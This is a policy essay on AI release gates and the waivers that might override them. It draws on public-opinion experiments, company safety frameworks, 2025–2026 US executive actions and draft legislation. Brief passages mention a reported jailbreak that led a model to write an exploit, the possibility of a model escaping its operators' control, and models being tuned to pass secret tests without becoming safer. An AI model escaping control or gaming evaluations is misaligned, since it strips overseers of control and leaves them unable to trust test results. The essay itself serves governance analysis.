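
Historians and political scientists have also doubted that audience costs matter much outside surveys. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they cannot back down, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them.

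A statute with a date and a certificate would address the objection about vague threats, but not the one about consistency. Voters who think the waiver was wise may not care that the government had promised to wait.

### Acting without Congress

A president who overrides a gate would also be making a decision that the law assigns to someone else. Two teams of political scientists have disagreed over whether Americans object to this in itself.

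Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual*, ran five experiments within national surveys. In one, they described President Obama's effort to cap student loan payments. Support was 73% among people told he was working through Congress and 71% among those told he was acting alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Republicans liked the plan much less than Democrats did, but neither group cared how he pursued it. In another experiment, they asked whether presidents should sometimes bypass Congress, after reminding everyone that Obama had done so. Democrats strongly agreed, and almost all Republicans disagreed. Telling people that Congress was gridlocked changed only independents' views.

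*The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018) reports a different result, obtained by leaving out real politicians. Reeves and Rogowski asked about 1,700 adults to judge three invented presidential candidates with no stated party. Some people read that the candidate would work with Congress to pass a bill, and others read that the candidate would "act without Congress". The table shows how many percentage points worse the candidates did when they proposed to act alone.

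| Candidate's plan | Support for the candidate | Approval of how the candidate handled the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana for veterans | −12 | −19 |
| Tax breaks for corporations | −9 | −12 |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | −3 | −6 |

Reeves and Rogowski suggested that studies of real presidents miss the penalty because presidents act alone only where they expect the public to tolerate it. This criticism is reasonable, but their own design removed the party labels that people normally use to judge a president. The two results are compatible if Americans have some respect for procedure but mostly ignore it once they know the president's party. Voters would know the party of a president who waived an AI gate, so Christenson and Kriner's result is probably the better guide.

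More encouragingly for a gate, Reeves and Rogowski found that the penalty was largest among people who agreed with the candidate's policy. These are the voters whose support a leader most needs to keep. Opponents of the policy had little support to withdraw.

The candidate who wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe, and said the aim was to protect the region from a possible Russian invasion, comes closest to a leader waiving a release gate because of a rival. Acting without Congress made people about 20 points less likely to say that this candidate respected the rule of law, but it reduced support by only 3 points, which could have been chance.

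Who objects to a president's unilateral action may matter more than the reason the president gives for it. In *The Contextual Determinants of Support for Unilateral Action*, Reeves, Rogowski and colleagues (2017) varied the president, the legal tool, the policy and the justification, and found that support for acting alone hardly changed unless the experiment raised openly political considerations. In *Mobilizing the Public Against the President*, Christenson and Kriner (2017) ran five experiments and found that both constitutional and policy objections from Congress reduced support. This fits James Fearon's argument that citizens need an organisation to announce a violation.

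Reeves and Rogowski (2022), in *Unilateral Inaction*, compared a president who acted alone with one who accepted the status quo. Respondents preferred inaction, even when they wanted the policy. A minister who lets the gate's 60-day test run is also accepting the status quo, and may get more credit for patience than ministers assume. But nobody in those experiments was told that a rival would use the time to overtake the United States.

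### Voting against one's own side

A voter gives up nothing by disapproving of a leader, but may give up a good deal by voting for the other party. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, measured whether Americans would make that sacrifice. In 2018 they gave 1,691 people a series of choices between two candidates for a state legislature, with randomly assigned parties, policies and backgrounds. In some contests, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

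Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that real elections usually offer, the loss was only 3.5 points. When punishing their own party's candidate meant voting for the other party, about 13% of respondents did so. Support for a governor ruling by executive order, which is the offence most like overriding a gate, was among the positions respondents punished least. They punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than undemocratic positions.

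Graham and Svolik explain this with a simple model. On a single issue, a voter whose ideal position is *x* values a candidate with position *p* at

−*a*(*x* − *p*)² − *d* × *M*,

where *a* is how much the voter cares about the issue, *d* is how much the voter cares about democratic rules, and *M* is 1 if the candidate breaks them and 0 otherwise. Voters who are far from the other candidate on policy put up with the breach.

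Suppose that voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, the candidates stand at 4 and 6, *a* is 1 and *d* is 4. If the candidate at 6 breaks the rules, voters between 5 and 6 switch sides, and the candidate loses 10% of the electorate. If the candidates move apart to 3 and 7, only voters between 5 and 5.5 switch, and the loss is 5%. The loss is also 5% if the candidates stay at 4 and 6 but voters care twice as much about the issue.

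If an AI rivalry makes national security the main issue and one party looks much tougher than the other, that party can waive tests and lose few votes, even if voters value the tests as much as before. If both parties look equally tough, the rivalry gives voters no reason to excuse either. A gate that both parties helped write would therefore be safer than one written by a single party.

The same pattern appeared in a real election. On the eve of Montana's 2017 election for a US House seat, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Most voters had already cast absentee ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted on election day. Voters punished the assault by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

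### A rule in a real emergency

The experiments above took place in normal times. *Executive Power in Crisis* (Lowande and Rogowski, 2021) surveyed more than 8,000 American adults on 30 March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading and many states were under stay-at-home orders. It asked about 11 possible responses to the pandemic. Some people read that "President Trump signed an executive order", and others read that Trump and Republicans in Congress had passed a law.

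The method made no difference to support for the policies, even in counties with many cases or among people who worried more about their own health. Party and ideology predicted the answers much better. About 36% supported delaying that November's elections, and 32% supported dissolving Congress until its members could meet safely.

Lowande and Rogowski also tested whether a crisis makes people prefer a president who bypasses Congress, and found no sign that it does. However, they had no matching survey from before the pandemic, and they named Trump and his party in both versions. Respondents may therefore have failed to penalize acting alone because of the emergency, or because of partisanship, as in Christenson and Kriner's experiments.

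### Using nuclear weapons to save soldiers

Many scholars believe that the norm against using nuclear weapons has become so strong since 1945 that it amounts to a taboo. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether Americans would abandon that norm in a war. They told a representative sample that Iran had attacked a US warship and that Congress had declared war. The president could invade and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city.

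*Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that 60% of survey respondents would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering using nuclear weapons in a war.

The difference between approving and preferring especially matters for waivers. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that more people preferred the invasion to the strike that would kill 2 million. Most still said they would support the president who ordered the strike. A leader who acts first can therefore win the support of people who would have advised against the action, which is a serious problem for any gate that relies on the public's reaction afterwards.

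Support also depended on the alternatives. When Sagan and Valentino added a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a purely spiritual figure, 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. A laboratory that could offer a ten-day test might similarly draw support away from a waiver, because the public would no longer have to choose between a 60-day test and no test.

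*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same scenario to test how support for the strike changes with expected US troop deaths. Its 2,957 American participants read that continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 US troops, or read nothing about troop deaths. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as expected troop deaths rose. But even a forecast of 100 troop deaths produced significant support for the strike, which was expected to kill 2 million civilians.

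Participants were also more willing to use a nuclear weapon to cut troop deaths from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. If people think about AI the same way, a minister will gain more support by claiming that an untested model would eliminate a threat than that it would reduce one. Critics of the waiver would then have good reason to ask whether the threat would really disappear.

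These results support the view that norms fail in danger, even though the United States was going to win the war in every version and so faced less danger than in an existential rivalry. But they may exaggerate the effect. Many participants disliked Iran intensely and wanted revenge for an attack, whereas a rival that is merely ahead in AI has not killed anyone. The rule was also an unwritten norm, with no laboratory or legislature to defend it.

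Sagan and Valentino later looked for arguments that could reduce support for nuclear use. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes a 2025 study in which they showed people arguments for and against at the same time, as in a real debate. Legal and moral objections had little effect. The warning that a US strike would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies remained effective even after people had read the opposing case. Defenders of a gate may therefore persuade more people by warning that the rival will skip its own tests than by objecting that a waiver is illegal.

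### What Americans say about AI rules

In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, 80% of Americans said the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if it meant developing AI capabilities more slowly, while 9% preferred developing them as quickly as possible, even if it meant reducing those rules. The rest were unsure.

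That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults about something closer to a release gate. Sixty-four percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

Neither question mentioned China or the possible downsides of going slowly. Gallup's wording also paired safety with data security, which is popular on its own. A person could sincerely choose the rules in May and still forgive a president who waived them in June after announcing that a rival was two months away. In the nuclear experiments, the norm looked much weaker once people had to weigh it against soldiers' lives.

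A better test would copy the design of *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* and replace troop deaths with the rival's lead. All participants would read that a president had put an AI model into military use before the end of a 60-day test. Different groups would also read that China was a year behind, level, or two months ahead, and a control group would read nothing about China. The researchers could also vary whether the president published the waiver and whether the laboratory objected. If disapproval fell steadily as China's lead grew, they could estimate the discount for shared fear, which the models of waiver cost had to assume.

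### From a survey answer to a political penalty

In a survey experiment, every participant reads about the breach, but most voters never hear of most waivers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a waiver lowers a leader's approval by 16 points among people who know about it, and that 40% of voters do. Approval across the whole electorate then falls by 6.4 points. If a quarter of the voters who turn against the leader also change their vote, the leader loses the votes of 1.6% of the electorate. If a plausible excuse halves the reaction, the loss is 0.8%.

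Such a loss could still decide a close election, especially because each vote that moves to the opponent changes the margin by two. But a leader who has just been elected, or who can't run again, has less reason to care. The election will also depend on prices, jobs and many other things, and the waiver may be years old by then.

Voters could even reward a president for breaking the rule. Tomz's participants disliked a president who looked weak, and some voters will think a president who skips a test to keep up with China looks strong. Reeves and Rogowski found that acting alone did not generally make a candidate look like a stronger leader. That is some evidence against a reward, but their candidates were not responding to a crisis.

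Voters would therefore probably punish a leader only slightly for a waiver justified by a rival's progress, and the leader's own supporters would punish the leader least. The penalty would be larger if legislators from the leader's party objected, if the intelligence about the rival turned out to be wrong, or if the untested model caused visible harm. The last two usually happen too late to stop the waiver.

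## What happened to AI release gates from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have run checks on new models while competing with real rivals, whereas survey respondents react to hypothetical waivers. Most of these checks were weaker than a release gate, because nobody had to pass them or because the people they applied to could rewrite them. They still give some evidence of how rivalry affects a safety check and what counteracts that effect.

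### Competitor clauses in company policies

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they didn't. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

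OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for dangerous abilities such as hacking. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" without adequate safeguards. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The stated reason is competition between companies, and the clause does not mention China.

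On paper, this waiver clause is stricter than the American ones for border barriers and arms sales because it sets a minimum. But that minimum depends on the least careful rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay above the other, but both could lower their safeguards toward a third company's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Its chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse but the internal safety group cannot block.

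Anthropic's policy had an escape clause too, in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, it applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stronger measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

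Anthropic again gave competition between companies as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of pressure it expected from rivals but did not yet face.

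Anthropic's second reason was that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. American lawyers had a similar incentive under the torture ban, which allowed no exceptions, and they narrowed the meaning of "torture".

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy has "no pre-deployment gate mechanism". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had already responded to this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and would give other companies an excuse. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to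 a promise they had doubted Anthropic would keep, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

Anthropic has replaced the promise with a risk report, published every three to six months, that explains why it went ahead. A reader who finds the explanation poor cannot delay the model, just as nobody can stop the American waivers that officials must announce.

Company checks have also become stricter. OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing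 power as the activity it monitored. It accepted the delays and extra computing while competing with Anthropic and others.

The slowdown was brief for Astra itself. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might be "Critical" and released it 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating and described stronger protections against harmful hacking. The threshold therefore seems to have changed how OpenAI built and released the model, but OpenAI alone decided when the protections were good enough.

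### The ceremony that Trump called off

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on their tests but did not make them pass any. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order. Donald Trump still campaigned against it as a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation", and repealed it on his first day back in office. He cited innovation and American leadership in general, but did not claim that China was about to overtake the United States.

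Some testing continued under agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading companies.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House then drafted an order inviting companies to show the government their most powerful models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026).

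China was the stated reason, but there may have been others. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several technology executives could not attend. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, AI companies and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had warned that the draft's 90-day review would be too burdensome. Companies would want a short review even if China had no AI industry, but they can use the rivalry to make a patriotic argument for one. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

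Trump signed the order privately 12 days later. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, found it almost identical to the draft, except that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Executives at several of the largest AI firms had meanwhile told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful.

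The argument about rivalry thus shortened the review by two thirds but did not end it. That fits the idea that a worried government will shorten a test rather than skip it, although even the 90-day version was voluntary. Madison's reasoning fits less well. It suggests that a country with a comfortable lead can safely keep its limits, but Trump gave the American lead as his reason for loosening one.

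### A voluntary review for companies and faster use by the state

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

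The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for a company that does not take part. It also rules out using its review provisions to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue the government under it for unfavourable treatment.

Three days later, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which concerns the government's own use of AI. Under the memorandum, according to the Congressional Research Service, national security agencies are to work with industry to give their staff wide access to the most advanced models. The systems must be reliable and controllable and must operate within the law. But the stated purpose is to accelerate the use of AI, and the service's summary includes no mention of an outside test that a model must pass before agencies use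 it.

Within one week, the president invited companies to wait and told the security agencies to hurry. The two policies overlap because agencies that review a model before its release learn what it can do before almost anyone else, and the order asks them to assess how such models could help with attack as well as defence. An agency that finds a model useful has little reason to want a long delay before using it.

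### The June controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round safeguards, that led Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one.

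On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement ten days earlier, but the government used its separate powers over exports, which the order had left untouched.

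The stated reason was national security. The administration feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specifics. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted. The ban on foreign users suggests that in June the government was worried about what American models might give to rivals, whereas Trump's concern about rivals in May had been that American companies would be slowed down.

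The evidence for the danger looks thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the Commerce Department's own testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after a repair. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, so some people suspected a grudge. Officials can find a pretext for either decision, citing a safety scare to hold a model back or a rival to let one through.

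The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a limited group, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, so some government users got their model back before the public did. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

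Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. He added that this would strengthen American leadership in AI. He used the word "approve" even though the government did not license AI models. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

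On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was voluntary "in name only". This is plausible, but nobody can know what OpenAI would have done without the June controls.

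### Rivalry loosened the checks and alarm tightened them

| Date | Change | Effect | Was competition the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Looser | Partly, as innovation and US leadership |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's competitor clause | Could become looser | Yes, between companies |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied pause | Looser | Yes, between companies |
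| May–June 2026 | Review cut from 90 days to 30 | Looser | Yes, with China |
| 12 June 2026 | Controls on Mythos and Fable | Tighter | No, misuse by hostile users |
| 26 June 2026 | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Tighter | OpenAI cited only the government's request |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows its training | Tighter | No, a security incident and Astra's abilities |

Governments seem more likely to act on a specific danger than a general one, even when the evidence is weak. On 21 May, US officials were considering a delay to every future model, while on 12 June they had a report about one particular model. The United States had not become less worried about China between those dates, so the theory that rivalry always destroys safety checks can't explain the second half of the table.

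The June controls also show that a state in a race will sometimes accept a delay. The administration kept one of the strongest American models off the market for 18 days, close to a third of the length of a 60-day test. But it was restricting the public and foreign users, and it could restore access for its own agencies whenever it chose. Nobody asked the armed forces to wait for a certificate, so the record offers much more evidence about whether a government will use a gate than about whether it will obey one.

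Trump shortened the review in 12 days, and the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. The speed of these changes is a warning that the executive can just as easily withdraw a check that it created by letter. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would also have made it harder to drop the controls without explaining what had changed.

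### The unpublished review framework

Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the review framework was ready and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

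The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for the documents, Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed very little in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy.

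Order 14409 classifies the hacking tests and promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property. One argument for this secrecy is that attackers could learn from published tests which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do well on those tests without making the models safer. Companies might also refuse to hand over an unreleased model if its details could leak. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that attackers could target sensitive model details collected in government systems.

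These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't justify hiding the procedure. The government could publish which models the review covers, how long it lasts and who makes the decision without revealing a single question. In October, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System* that outsiders still did not know which models were covered, who had access to the framework, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

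Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were largely absent from the preview that bigger companies received. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company that competes with one his family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

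The main problem for the theory of self-enforcing rules is that the public cannot see when officials waive a secret gate. Suppose the framework sets a 30-day review and officials clear a favoured model after five days. Outsiders who did not know about the 30-day rule would not recognise the exception, so no focal point could form around it.

The public learned about the government's two June interventions mainly because the companies announced them. A company has good reason to complain when officials hold back its model, but not when they clear it early, and it may welcome a military contract for a model that has not finished its tests. Company announcements will therefore reveal many more cases of strictness than of leniency.

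PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers who answer to the people who want a model quickly are not independent, so they are poorly placed to object when those people skip a test.

On 29 September, AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Such promises by companies would not stop a ministry from using a model early.

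### China's check on public services

China has had a mandatory check since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The assessment covers political content in detail, as well as other harms. The rules' stated aims include healthy development, national security and the public interest, but not keeping up with the United States. The rules exempt companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under that wording, a ministry or army unit that ran a model internally would not have to file anything. An American official who wanted to skip a test could therefore fairly argue that China's filing system gives no assurance about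 what the Chinese military does, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about NSPM-11.

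## Waiver clauses in AI laws and bills, and how to write each kind

The checks that loosened between 2023 and 2026 were company policies and executive orders, which one person can rewrite. A statute is harder to change, so its exact wording matters more. The European Union has a broad AI law, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models. By early December 2026, members of Congress had also proposed several federal bills. Most of these laws and bills regulate companies in detail but barely cover the government's own use of AI.

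### Laws already passed

The EU AI Act exempts military systems, so a defence ministry needs a waiver for a system only if someone also puts it to civilian use. The waiver in Article 46 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but not the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful of these models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they don't need anyone's approval before release.

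The Act covers a company that builds a high-risk system only for its own use. Article 46 has no rule on court review of waivers, so anyone who objects to one has to rely on ordinary national or EU procedures.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws don't require developers to get an outside laboratory's certificate before releasing a model, so there is no gate for a government to waive. American states also cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so even a strict Californian gate would not stop the Pentagon from running a model it already had.

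### Proposals in Congress

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would require companies to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The agency would also get the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. The NSA would then give the company security advice, which the company could ignore. The bill would therefore delay release without requiring the model to pass any test.

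The minimum fine is $100,000 a day. At that rate, 21 days of early sales would cost $2.1 million, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. Before acting, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over for testing. A company that had published the weights for anyone to download could not withdraw them.

The bill's testing section has no waiver clause and no rule on court review. It applies when a company "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model, so it probably doesn't cover a model used only inside the company. It also doesn't limit what the NSA may do with the weights. The agency would get every model three weeks before the public, and the section wouldn't stop it from using the model right away.

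The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let developers release models without approval. Independent, government-licensed organisations would review the largest developers' safety work. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing, deploying or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company had never sold it. A reviewer who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but only for the secretary's "consideration", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

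A government that wanted to use a dangerous model would hardly need a waiver under this bill, because the secretary could choose not to issue an order. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the secretary could not stop a model because of what the armed forces lawfully did with it. An order issued for another reason might stop a company from supplying the Pentagon, but the secretary could word the order to affect only other customers.

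Obernolte's main partner on the bill, Lori Trahan, later revised it without him. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the new version with two other proposals from early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a release gate, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
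- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before outside release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
- The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bill's sponsors want these orders for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

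The comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes no special rule for the government's own use in any of the three. Silence on this point usually favours the government, because American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). An agency that trained its own model could therefore argue that a gate written for "persons" and "developers" did not apply to it. The commerce secretary also works for the president, so the president could settle any dispute between the regulator and the Pentagon.

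### Writing a gate with no waiver

If a law has no waiver clause, officials can still look for authority in other laws, such as the Defense Production Act. The July FRONTIER bill has a clause that drafters could adapt to prevent this. It makes the bill's emergency procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not authorise such a restriction unless they expressly referred to that procedure, and a developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. A gate could apply the same idea to permission:

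> No officer of the United States, including the President, may use a covered model, or order anyone to supply it, before the laboratory has certified it. No other law authorises such use or such an order unless it expressly refers to this section.

The drafters would also have to remove the Defense Production Act's protection for companies that obey an invalid order. They could make officials personally liable. Under the FRONTIER bill, anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation of a stop order could go to prison for up to ten years. A similar offence might worry a defence official, but the Justice Department could decline to prosecute and the president could pardon the official. A later Congress could still repeal the gate, and a president could still claim a constitutional power to ignore it in wartime.

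Putting the gate in the constitution would prevent a legislature from repealing it by ordinary law. In the United States, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress and the approval of 38 states. But a constitution is a bad place for technical details, because they need regular revision. The FRONTIER bill, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would make officials reconsider that figure at least every two years. A constitutional gate would probably have to state a principle, such as independent testing before use, and leave the thresholds and the list of tests to ordinary law. A frightened legislature could then weaken the tests without amending the constitution.

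A technical lock doesn't depend on officials obeying the law. A developer could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several holders, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7, and any two holders together should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

*y* = 7 + 4*x*.

The first holder gets the point (1, 11), the second gets (2, 15) and the third gets (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which shows that *y* is 7 when *x* is 0. One point reveals nothing about that value, because a line through it could have any *y* at *x* = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that prevents anyone from guessing the value from the size of a share. To require three holders, the developer uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to determine.

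The laboratory, the developer, the defence ministry, a judge and an opposition legislator could each hold a share of the model's decryption key, with any three shares enough to decrypt it. The model would remain available even if an attack killed two of the holders. But the developer has an unencrypted copy when training ends, and the state could seize that copy or train its own model. Any three holders who agree can also decrypt the model within the hour, so the arrangement works more like a waiver that needs three signatures than like a ban.

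A ban with no waivers makes most sense for publishing model weights, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. A government that fears a rival needs a copy on its own network and has almost no reason to publish one. A law could therefore forbid waivers for publishing weights and still allow waivers for closed use. Closed use can also become irreversible if a spy steals the model or it escapes its operators' control, so those waivers should require strong security.

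A ban also means that nobody has to judge classified evidence about the rival. The case for a ban is weakest for closed military use when a lead is only a few weeks, because the benefit of waiting may then be smaller than the danger of falling behind.

### Writing a slow waiver

A waiting period is much more useful if testing continues during it. In the 60-day example, the law could require the laboratory to spend the first ten days checking whether the model obeys its operators and whether thieves could easily copy it. A waiver could take effect on day 11, but only for uses that those tests covered. The other tests would continue until day 60, and a bad result would end the waiver. A state with a three-week lead would lose about half of it instead of all.

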